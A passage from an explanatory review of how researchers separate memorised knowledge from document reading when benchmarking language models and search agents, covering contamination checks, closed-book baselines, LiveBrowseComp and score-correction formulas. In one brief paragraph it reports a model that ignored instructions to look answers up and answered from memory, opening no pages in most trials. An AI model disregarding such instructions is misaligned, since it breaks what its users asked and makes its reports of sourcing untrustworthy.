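| Broad knowledge | No | Only partly | No |
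| Guessable answer formats | No | No | Mostly |

Even when documents are private, a model can use its broad knowledge to guess what they are likely to contain. For example, a standard contract will often have a standard notice period. This knowledge may be useful to a firm that uses such contracts, but it becomes dangerous when one contract has an unusual clause.

The causes are hard to separate when they occur together. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Bangladeshi customs rules, with and without the documents. Some questions have four options, and a model that picks the right one without the documents may have memorised the rule, since the rules are public and the researchers chose models trained recently enough to have seen them. It may also have ruled out weak options, even though the researchers designed the wrong ones to look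 like the right one.

Fact-checking has the same ambiguity. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every model did better than chance at judging claims without evidence, and adding the gold evidence raised accuracy by at most 20 points. The study attributes the above-chance accuracy to the models' stored knowledge, but some claims may also sound false because of their wording, and the scores can't rule that out.

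### How researchers look for contamination

Leaked items and memorised documents are both forms of contamination, and the most direct way to look for either is to search the model's training data. Li (2023) recounts in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* that the developers of GPT-3 flagged a test example if any run of 13 words in it also appeared in the training data. The developers of PaLM, a Google model, flagged an example if at least 70% of its eight-word runs appeared there.

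A match between a test example and the training data doesn't show that the answer leaked. Over 90% of the examples in SQuAD's second version and two other reading tests counted as contaminated under the GPT-3 rule, but these tests contain long passages that may match when the questions don't. Li therefore distinguishes cases where only the input appeared in the training data from those where the answer appeared too. Searches for matches also miss paraphrases and translations, and few outsiders can run them because most developers keep their training data private. Gu and colleagues searched an exception, a fully public corpus.

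A match may also make little difference to the score. According to Li, GPT-3 did only 1–2% worse on the uncontaminated part of two benchmarks, but 6% worse on the uncontaminated part of SQuAD. The largest Llama 2 model scored 78.8 on the contaminated part of a test of everyday reasoning and 63.5 on the uncontaminated part. Contamination may not be the only cause of that gap, because texts that people copy around the web may be easier in other ways.

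When a model's training data is private, researchers can search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. The share of questions in a model's training data may be different, because the model may not have been trained on the pages found, or may have been trained on pages the search missed.

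Other methods test the model directly. Li used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text $d$ of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), Li calculated

$$P(d) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(d_i \mid d_{<i}),$$

where $q(d_i \mid d_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. (This is strictly the logarithm of perplexity.) Low values mean that the model found the text easy to predict, perhaps because it had seen it before.

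Some texts are easier to predict than others, so Li needed something to compare the values with. For reading tests based on Wikipedia, Li used Wikipedia articles from the period covered by each model's training data and articles created after the models' release. GPT-3 and the larger LLaMA models predicted the test passages better than the new articles, which suggests that the models had seen the passages. Li measured only the passages for these tests, so the result doesn't show whether the questions had leaked. The comparison also depends on the two sets of articles being equally predictable. On a benchmark of BBC news stories with summaries, one LLaMA model predicted the benchmark text even better than BBC stories from its training period, so something other than exposure may have made that text easy to predict.

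### Quizzes and the need for a control

Another way to test for contamination is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy M and Karmakar did this with the same 513 MMLU questions, hiding a word of the question in one version and one of the wrong options in the other. They counted a question as contaminated if the model recovered the exact word or at least half of the option. On average, six models did so for 72.5% of the questions, more than five times the share that the web search flagged.

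Reddy M and Karmakar compare the missing-word results with a 0.002% chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. But language models learn by predicting missing words, and the rest of a sentence usually narrows the possibilities to a few. Wrong options can be predictable too. If three options are sodium, potassium and magnesium, calcium is a good guess for the fourth. Measuring how much of the 72.5% reflects memory would require the same test on comparable unpublished questions.

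DeepSeek-R1 never recovered a word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. It also scored only 29% on ordinary four-option questions in the same study, close to chance. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the partial matches as a form of distributed memory, but a fault in how the study collected or marked the model's answers seems at least as likely.

They also reworded 100 questions so that each described its subject indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, as one would expect if the models had memorised the original wording. But indirect questions may also be harder to understand, and GPT-4o's score rose slightly.

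In *Seeing Is Locating* (November 2026), Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues tested whether two commercial models had memorised a published set of location descriptions, each giving coordinates, an address and nearby places. For each of 200 locations, they showed the models the published description alongside three copies with tiny changes to the numbers, and asked which one had appeared in a public dataset. They rotated the order of the options and averaged the results because one model, GPT-6 Luna, chose the first option 97% of the time.

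After averaging, GPT-6 Luna favoured the published text on 47.2% of items, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Wongso and colleagues also built 200 unpublished descriptions by combining one location's address with another's nearby places, and made near-copies of these in the same way. GPT-6 Luna favoured the unaltered version on 47.2% of those items too, so its preference evidently came from something about the unaltered texts themselves, such as more natural-looking numbers, rather than from memorisation. The other model, Jev-1.14, favoured the original on 38.5% of published items and 31.0% of unpublished ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

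The control removes the evidence for memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the models weren't trained on the published descriptions. Some near-copies differed from the originals only in the fifth decimal place of a coordinate. A model could have learned a good deal about a place from its description and still fail to distinguish the original from such a close copy.

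## Do search agents find answers or confirm what they already know?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers supplied the documents. A search agent, which is a language model connected to a search tool, has to find them itself. It writes a query, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again until it is ready to answer. A correct answer may mean that the search succeeded, but the agent may also have remembered the answer, or a likely candidate, and used the search only to check it.

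### Why BrowseComp seemed to require search

OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for search agents, in 2025. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the question writers started from a fact and combined several of its characteristics into a question whose answer would be hard to find but easy to verify. One question, which appears in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), asks for a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent over thirty years in law enforcement.

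The writers checked that several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o with and without browsing, failed each question, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. These checks removed questions that the models of early 2025 could answer from memory, but later models may be able to answer more from memory. The design also suits a model that can recall the casts of many series. It can recall a likely series and check three actors, which is much easier than searching for every actor born in Tennessee.

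BrowseComp doesn't come with supporting pages, and web results change over time, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of its questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for agents to search. Student annotators checked that the collection supported every clue in each question. Each question needed 6.1 supporting documents on average. To find decoys, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected the pages Google returned for them, which may fit one clue but not the others.

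GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of these questions when it was given all the supporting documents at once, but only 35.4% when it had to search for them with the best search tool in the main comparison. Finding the documents therefore seemed to be the hard part, although neither figure shows how many answers GPT-4.1 could have given from memory. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus are both still in use. *Jais 3* (November 2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric models, gives BrowseComp-Plus scores for the smaller models and BrowseComp scores for the largest.

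### Answers without any search

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested how much search contributes to these scores. It first gave six models questions from four benchmarks without search tools. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 got the highest score on BrowseComp-ZH. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes that benchmark as 289 Chinese questions, each written by working backwards from a short answer. On BrowseComp itself, scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

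These figures are higher than ordinary accuracy would be. Each model made four attempts at every question, and the researchers counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right on one attempt, independently of the others, its chance of solving the question is

$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

A model with a 13.7% chance of answering each question correctly would get 44.5% of them right at least once in four attempts. In practice, the chances vary between questions. MiniMax M2.5's average accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 11.1%, if it was right only once on each question it solved, or as high as 44.5%, if it was right all four times.

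When the aim is to discard questions that don't need search, it makes sense to count a question as answerable from memory if any attempt without search succeeds. *SearchArt* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for search agents, keeps a task at full priority only if a model without search fails it on every attempt. But the same rule overstates how often an agent could answer from memory in a single run.

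The 38.9% average also combines benchmarks with different purposes. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning, so correct answers without search are less surprising there than on BrowseComp. The models' settings differed too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the lowest score, answered with its reasoning mode off, while the Kimi and GLM models could reason at length.

MiniMax M2.5 has 230 billion parameters, the fewest of any open model in the study, and smaller models usually remember less. Yet it scored 44.5% closed-book on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, while the next best model scored 25.5%. Contamination with BrowseComp's questions or answers could explain this more easily than broad knowledge, but a closed-book score can't distinguish the two.

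Much smaller models can hardly answer these questions. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested several agents without search on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and none got more than 2% right. Four attempts would raise that to 8% at most. The same agents answered 19% to 69% of questions from HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that BrowseComp-Plus questions cannot be answered without documents. That holds for the models they tested, the largest of which was GPT-5 mini, but not for the larger models in *LiveBrowseComp*.

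### Searching without the supporting documents

In its second test, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the decoys and irrelevant pages. Agents could search as usual but could never find support for the right answer. All six did worse than they had without search, where a question again counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded.

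| Model | Closed-book | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers argue that a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep its plausible answer. They interpret the fall as a sign of what they call *intrinsic knowledge dependence*, in which agents generate candidate answers from memory and use search mainly to confirm them. When the search doesn't confirm an answer the agent already had, it leads the agent away from that answer.

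But an agent that answered from memory and ignored its search results would have scored about the same in both columns. With the documents removed, the agents scored about three-quarters lower than they did closed-book. They often failed to give the right answer even when they could have recalled it. Their memory may have supplied the candidate answers, but what they retrieved, or failed to retrieve, evidently affected which answer they gave.

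Decoys could account for some of the fall. An agent might remember the right television series, read about another that fits two of the clues, and switch to it. That error would come from trusting the retrieved pages too much rather than too little.

Some agents may also have declined to answer. The closed-book prompt had instructions to make a "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt had instructions to avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that reached its limit on steps or text was then told to answer from the information it had gathered, which again discourages answers from memory. The test therefore changed the instructions as well as the documents. The Kimi models' scores still fell steeply with a different search prompt, so the default wording can't be the whole explanation. But the paper reports only the share of correct answers, so an agent that was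 misled by a decoy gets the same score as one that said it had found no support.

Rousseau and colleagues separated these outcomes. They replaced the search tool with a program that wrote a document for each query, which let them make every result irrelevant. In that condition, 21% of runs on BrowseComp-Plus questions ended because the agent had used all 100 of its searches, and 16% ended without a properly marked answer. In almost all the rest, the agent either gave a wrong answer or said it didn't know, in roughly equal numbers, although another table in the paper implies fewer admissions of not knowing. These agents remembered almost none of the answers, so they had few correct ones to abandon, but the breakdown shows that a single accuracy figure can combine several kinds of failure.

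Their HotpotQA results show agents failing to give answers they knew. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini answered 68.5% of the questions correctly with no search tool but at most 48% when every search result was irrelevant. It used up its searches in 70% of its runs across the two benchmarks. With low effort it never ran out, and its accuracy stayed at about 60% in both conditions. An agent can therefore score below its closed-book accuracy because it doesn't stop searching.

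Agents also vary in how much they defer to their search results. When every relevant document contained false information, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 65.5% without searching. If agents in both conditions of the *LiveBrowseComp* test received the same instructions and were asked for their best guess at the end, the results would show how much of the fall came from forgetting or deference and how much from caution.

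### Where the queries come from

The third test looked at how agents search when the supporting documents are available. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query on BrowseComp-Plus had first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. The share rose above 60% in later rounds, when agents had read more pages and might have been expected to take more of their leads from them.

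*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, also reports that agents guess a target from memory and then look for pages to confirm or refute it, whereas human experts narrow their searches with filters and named entities. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model recognised encyclopedia content and answered from memory despite instructions to look the answers up. In one set-up, it opened no pages in most trials.

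A query from the model's own reasoning may be a remembered answer, an inference from earlier results, or a guess that the agent expects to rule out. People also search this way, and BrowseComp encourages it because its answers are easy to verify. For example, an agent might guess a series, read that no one in the cast was born in Tennessee, and move on because of what it read. Confirmation becomes a problem when the agent would give the same answer whatever the page contained, and knowing where a query came from doesn't show whether it would.

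The researchers also measured more directly whether agents use what they read. They counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The four models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting evidence they retrieved. Some of the rest may have been redundant, since each question has about six supporting documents and several may establish the same point. Agents may also have used some of it after the three rounds. Even so, leaving more than two-thirds of the supporting evidence unused is a poor result for agents whose main task is to find it.

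An earlier benchmark, SeekBench, applied a stricter test to each step of an agent's reasoning. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, had experts annotate 190 runs and then used a language model to judge 28,493 more. The agents were versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, so they are much smaller than those in *LiveBrowseComp*. If $G_{i,t}$ is 1 when retrieved evidence supports reasoning step $t$ of run $i$, and 0 otherwise, an agent's score over $N$ runs is

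$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} G_{i,t},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of reasoning steps in the run. The highest score was 0.27, so on average the evidence supported barely a quarter of the best agent's steps. That agent was the ordinary model with a few worked examples in its prompt. It beat all four agents that had gone through further training to search, although three of those four gave more accurate final answers.

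The scoring rule accounts for part of this. The judge marked a step as unsupported if any factual claim in it lacked near-verbatim support, or if it contained no factual claim. A step such as "I should look for the director next" therefore counts against the agent, which helps explain why every agent scored below 0.2 on planning steps. On steps that drew conclusions from search results, the best agent scored 0.63.

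Shao and colleagues also recorded whether agents had found clear and sufficient evidence before they answered. The untrained model answered without such evidence in 63.1% of runs, and the trained agents did so in 35.3%. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with such evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. The researchers had already discarded questions that agents could answer without searching, so the 8.4% probably understates how often agents would answer correctly from memory or by luck on the full benchmarks.

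In one run, an agent was asked to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a page saying that the comedian Jack Dee had won, wrote that it still had to find the winner, and kept searching. It eventually answered "Jack Dee" and got full credit. Its reasoning did not use the page, but nobody can tell from the run whether the answer came from memory or from the page. SeekBench measures only whether the evidence supports what an agent writes.

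### Questions about the previous 90 days

If an agent has no useful candidate answer in memory, it can't succeed by confirming one. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore introduces 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and exclude widely reported events. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026. One clue is that the film's production company is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero.

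Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped a question if they found any. They also dropped any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. Without search, every model scored below 2%, so these models could answer almost none of the questions from memory, at least in the spring of 2026.

With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. These scores are accuracies averaged over four attempts. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

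The new questions could be harder. To check this, the researchers asked people who hadn't written any of the questions to try both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the sets are about equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents, because people left about 70% of each set unsolved and those questions could differ in difficulty. All the agents also used the same search service, which may cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones.

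The number of turns agents took also supports the researchers' explanation. On BrowseComp, agents solved a cluster of questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. That cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

The researchers also argue that the models' order changed because some had relied on memory more than others:

| Model | BrowseComp (rank) | LiveBrowseComp (rank) |
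|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% (1) | 41.5% (2) |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% (2) | 43.2% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% (3) | 41.4% (3) |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% (4) | 33.9% (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% (5) | 40.0% (4) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% (6) | 31.7% (8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% (7) | 38.3% (5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% (8) | 30.5% (9) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% (9) | 28.0% (11) |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% (10) | 28.5% (10) |
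| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% (11) | 37.6% (6) |

They measured the change with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH but 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark. (The scores in the table give 0.77.)

Most of that difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.86 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH for the same ten models. DeepSeek v3.2 may search well but score low on BrowseComp because it remembers less, but one model isn't enough to establish a general pattern. Some of the other changes are small enough to be chance. With 335 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points, and the top four models are within 3.2 points of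 one another.

If memory had inflated the BrowseComp scores, the models with the best closed-book scores should have lost the most on the new questions. The evidence for this is mixed. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score and lost 32.4 points, but GLM 5.1, with about half that score, lost 34.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly the same closed-book score as GLM 5.1 and lost only 23.1. Memory probably explains much of the general fall in scores, but these results don't show that it made some models fall further than others.

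## Does subtracting the no-document score solve the problem?

The simplest remedy is to run the same questions with and without the documents and subtract the second score from the first. The difference can understate how many questions the model can answer by reading, because it leaves out answers that the model remembers but could also read. If a model scores 80% with the documents and 60% without them, the difference is 20 points, even if the model could also find many of the remembered answers in the documents.

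### What two scores can establish

Systems A and B both scored 80% with the documents, but without them A would score 10% and B 60%. Assume for now that a document never makes a system miss a question it could answer from memory. Then, out of 100 questions, the 80 that System B gets right with the documents include all 60 it can answer from memory. It must have read the answers to the other 20. It may also be able to read the answers to anywhere from none to all of the 60, so the share it can read is between 20% and 80%. For System A, the same reasoning gives 70% to 80%.

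If $a$ is the accuracy with documents, $k$ the closed-book accuracy and $r$ the share of answers the model can read, then

$$a - k \le r \le a.$$

The range is exactly as wide as the closed-book score, so subtraction works best when that score is low. On MADQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.6% with search and 10.7% without, which puts $r$ between 70% and 81%. The ranges for Systems A and B overlap, so these scores alone don't prove that A is the better reader.

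The plain difference, $a-k$, is the bottom of the range, and it penalises a model for what it remembers. Suppose one model remembers 60% of the answers and can find 80% by reading the documents, while another remembers 10% and can find 50%, with memory and reading independent in both. They score 92% and 55% with the documents, so the worse reader has the larger gain, 45 points compared with 32.

Subtraction understates reading even more if documents sometimes lead a system to abandon correct answers it remembered. If the documents led System B to abandon five such answers, memory could account for at most 55 of its 80 correct answers, so at least 25 must have come from the documents.

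*MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a passage makes a model lose a correct answer. The researchers asked 7,560 questions without any text and again with one short passage containing the answer. Three models were right without the passage but wrong with it on only 0.54% to 0.67% of the questions. But a model can lose only the answers it gets right without the passage. GPT-4o got 45.8% of the questions right unaided and lost about one in eighty of those answers, while Llama-2 7B got 6.6% right and lost about one in ten. Longer or less relevant texts can do more damage, as when search agents scored far below their closed-book accuracy after researchers removed the supporting documents.

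The bottom of the range can also be too high, because the text around a fact can prompt a model to recall it. Some of the 20 answers credited to System B's reading might have come from memory.

Lucky guesses complicate the closed-book score itself. A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right, scores $k+(1-k)c$. *CLADE* (2026) solves this for $k$:

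$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}.$$

In one test, a small model had to pick the disease that a drug treats, or is otherwise linked to, from five options. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, it was right 25.1% of the time. Chance is 20%, so the formula implies that it knew only 6.4% of the answers. The formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If the model can rule out weak options, the formula will overestimate how much it knows.

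### Adding a score for the gold evidence

A gain of 20 points could be nearly all that the documents had to offer or only a small part of it. Xia therefore combines the closed-book and oracle conditions with two others. In the full-context condition, the model gets a long text in which the gold evidence sits among irrelevant passages. In the retrieved-evidence condition, it gets only the passages that a search program picks from that text. The questions, the model and the scoring stay the same throughout. If $S_{no}$ and $S_{oracle}$ are the scores with no evidence and with the gold evidence, and $S_c$ is the score with either the full or the retrieved text, the measure is

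$$\frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}.$$

A value of 1 means the text helped the model as much as the isolated gold evidence did, and 0 means it didn't help at all. For example, two models may each gain 0.30 from the full text. If the gold evidence would have added 0.40 to one score and 0.80 to the other, their ratios are 0.75 and 0.375.

The division can also remove the penalty on memory. Suppose a model remembers a share $k$ of the answers, can read $r$ from the full text and $q$ from the gold evidence, and remembers and reads independently. The ratio becomes

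$$\frac{(1-k)r}{(1-k)q} = \frac{r}{q},$$

and $k$ drops out. If both systems could answer everything from the gold evidence, System A's ratio would be 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, and System B's would be 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. Those are the reading rates they started with. The result depends on independence, though, and familiarity with a subject probably helps a model read about it.

Xia tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on 900 questions. With four conditions each, that makes 18,000 predictions. The score measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.236 with no evidence, 0.702 with the full text and 0.804 with the gold evidence, so its ratio is

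$$\frac{0.702-0.236}{0.804-0.236} = 0.82.$$

Xia reports 0.787 for the same data because the published figure averages separate ratios for groups of similar questions, with each ratio limited to between 0 and 1.

The ratio is meaningless when the gold evidence doesn't raise the score, because the denominator is then zero or negative. This can happen because the model already knows the answers or because the gold evidence is incomplete. For the three models in Xia's main comparison, 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups failed this way, and all of them consisted of questions that compare two things. Together, the failed groups contained only 13 to 16 of the 200 questions. Models scored 0.70 to 0.78 on these groups with no evidence, compared with 0.24 to 0.30 on the whole set. Leaving these groups out therefore removes questions on which memory or guessing worked best.

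A small positive denominator also makes the ratio unstable. If a model scores 0.80 with no evidence and 0.85 with the gold evidence, the denominator is 0.05, so a change of 0.02 in its full-text score changes the ratio by 0.4.

In the table, the first three columns cover all 200 HotpotQA questions, and the ratios cover only the groups with a positive denominator.

| Model | No evidence | Full text | Gold evidence | Ratio, full text | Ratio, retrieved |
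|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.352 | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.809 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.906 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.557 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.791 | 0.719 | 0.536 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.649 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.568 |

Mistral has the best score both with the full text and with no evidence, but Qwen2.5 overtakes it on the ratio. Qwen2.5's lead may not be reliable, because its ratio fell to 0.845 when Xia repeated the test with 500 questions.

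All five models did better with the full text than with the retrieved passages, both here and on a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. These questions need facts from several passages, and the search program often missed one. On a set of artificial examples, the models did better with the retrieved passages. No model scored above 0.022 there without evidence, so memory hardly mattered, but the ratios were only 0.52 to 0.76 with the full text, compared with at least 0.84 with the retrieved passages.

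Xia concludes that models have trouble finding and using evidence in a long text. When Xia tested three models on artificial examples, the full-text ratio fell from between 0.79 and 1.00 at 4,000 tokens to about 0.16 at 32,000. For the two Qwen models, it was about 0.6 at 8,000 tokens and 0.3 at 16,000, and at 32,000 they could use almost nothing outside the last fifth of the text. The same pattern would appear if the software had kept only about the last 5,000 tokens. Xia set the software's limit at 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, but the ratio is the same whether a model overlooks the evidence or never receives it.

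### An item-by-item comparison

Two total scores can hide changes that cancel out, so it is better to compare results question by question. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) did this with 98 questions about Mexican financial regulation. AI agents had checked that the passages supplied with each question contained every fact needed to answer it.

With the passages, eleven models got 95 to 98 of the 98 questions right (97% to 100%). Ten of the models also answered without the passages and got only 16 to 36 right (16% to 37%). Each of the ten got between 62 and 79 questions right only when it had the passages. No model got a question wrong with the passages after getting it right without them. That fits the assumption that a document never makes a model miss a question it can answer from memory, but it is a weak test, because the ten models gave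 only six wrong answers in total when they had the passages.

Kimi-K3 had the highest score without the passages, answering 36 of the 98 questions correctly, and it answered all 98 correctly with them. It can therefore answer between 62 and 98 of the questions by reading the passages. This is strong evidence that the passages mattered, but it leaves a wide range for how well the model reads.

The two runs also differed in their instructions, which let the models decline to answer only when they had no passages. To see how much this mattered, Hu and colleagues tried both instructions on 56 other questions, without passages in either case. Requiring an answer raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.7 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 12.5, but made no significant difference to the other eight models' scores. An effect of that size can't explain gaps of 63 to 81 points, but it could account for the whole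 gain on a benchmark where documents add only ten. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) calls the difference between scores with and without the document "context gain", but its two conditions also differ in their instructions and randomness setting.

Other choices can also change the closed-book score. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Subtracting a closed-book score measured without reasoning would therefore count some of those facts as coming from the document. When Hu and colleagues ran higher-tier Claude models inside an agent program, the models got 54 to 65 of the same 98 questions right without the passages. If a model got 65 right without the passages and nearly all right with them, the lower bound on the share of questions it answered by reading would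 be only about a third.

Telling a model to guess can lower its score. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions about images. GPT-5.1 did better when they asked the question as if the image were there than when they said the image was missing and told the model to guess.

The original benchmark counted 135 questions as covered because a search had returned passages similar to the question. A check found that the passages for 35 of these questions lacked some or all of the necessary facts. For nine of those 35, at least one model still answered correctly, usually noting that the fact came from outside the supplied texts, but the benchmark had counted those answers as grounded.

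The agents that checked the passages could see which answers a judge had marked wrong, and no human expert reviewed their decisions. The agents excluded 15 of the 16 questions that the first two models had both failed, 13 of them for lack of evidence. If the agents blamed the passages for wrong answers too readily, the near-perfect scores on the remaining 98 questions are partly due to this selection.

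### Deleting the questions instead

Another option is to delete the questions that models answer unaided, as Arya did for RECON. For a single model, this is closely related to subtraction. After deleting the 60 questions it answers from memory, System B gets 20 of the remaining 40 right, or 50%. System A loses only 10 questions and gets 70 of the remaining 90 right, or 78%. Both figures equal $(a-k)/(1-k)$, which is Xia's ratio for a model that can answer every question from the gold evidence.

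When researchers compare several models, subtraction uses each model's own closed-book score, while deletion usually relies on a few screening models. Other models may have memorized answers that the screening models have not. Park and colleagues removed the questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer without the text, but GPT-4o still scored 45.8% closed-book on the remaining questions.

Other filters have the same weakness. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) dropped reading questions that two of three screening models answered without the passage. A model outside the screening panel still got 33% of the remaining questions right without the passage, compared with 25% by chance. The same filter would have removed 64.4% of the questions from the RACE exams, so the researchers left that set unfiltered. The problem can be much larger when the answer options give clues. *Gated Against One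 Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered a set of legal exam questions until the screening model, shown only the options, scored 20.4%. GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, scored 51.5%.

The choice of screening model also affects which questions are removed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) ranked questions about videos by how easily a language model could answer them without the video. When the researchers swapped one language model for another of similar size, only 59.7% of the top 1,000 questions were the same. They conclude that "there is no single correct pruned set".

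Asadi and colleagues avoided relying on outside screeners by deleting every question that any of the compared models answered without the image. This treats the models alike, but it left only 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks, and the models' ranking changed on two of them.

Deleting the questions that were answered correctly without the image also distorts the scores. On a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The deletion leaves many questions whose wording points towards a wrong option, which can still mislead a model that has the image. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the new scores as comparisons among the tested models, not as absolute measures.

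*MEMORA* (Yu, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) shows how much filtering the questions can change a comparison between systems. The MEMORA system builds a memory from videos of people in their kitchens. The test had 2,763 multiple-choice questions about what those people did, each with "information not available" as an option. With Gemma-4-31B as the answering model, MEMORA scored 46.1% on the whole set, half a point behind the best rival system. On a filtered set of 1,122 questions, it scored 74.5%, 20.5 points ahead.

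The filter kept a question only if the same model failed it without any stored memory and MEMORA chose one of the substantive options. The second condition alone turned the half-point deficit into a 9.6-point lead, because it counted only questions that MEMORA chose to answer. The first condition widened the lead further, but it also removed unanswerable questions that the model without memory had correctly declined to answer. Yu, Yuan and Zhang report the filtered score beside the full one and warn that failing a question without memory is only "a proxy" for needing the stored experience. The model may have learned the answer in training but failed to produce it, or it may have made an unlucky guess.

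A benchmark can also keep every question and report each group's score separately. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, flags 1,601 questions as answerable without a source and compares them with 1,665 that depend on one. Every model configuration scored 26.6 to 39.6 points higher on the flagged questions. Some of that gap may exist because the flagged questions are easier, but readers can see both scores.

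### Why none of this certifies one answer

As with George Harrison's age, a model that gives the same answer with and without a document may still have used the document, so the MexRegQA results can't show whether the passages contributed to 36 of Kimi-K3's 98 correct answers. If a model is right only with the document, the document probably helped, either because the model read the answer there or because the text prompted it to recall the answer.

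The difference could also be chance, since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) gave a model stored notes, labelled each one as having helped, hurt or made no difference on a particular task, and then repeated the test with the notes in a new position. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two sets of labels scored 0.65, and labels from two different models scored 0.58. Over hundreds of questions, many of these changes cancel out, so an average can be fairly stable even when the individual labels are not.

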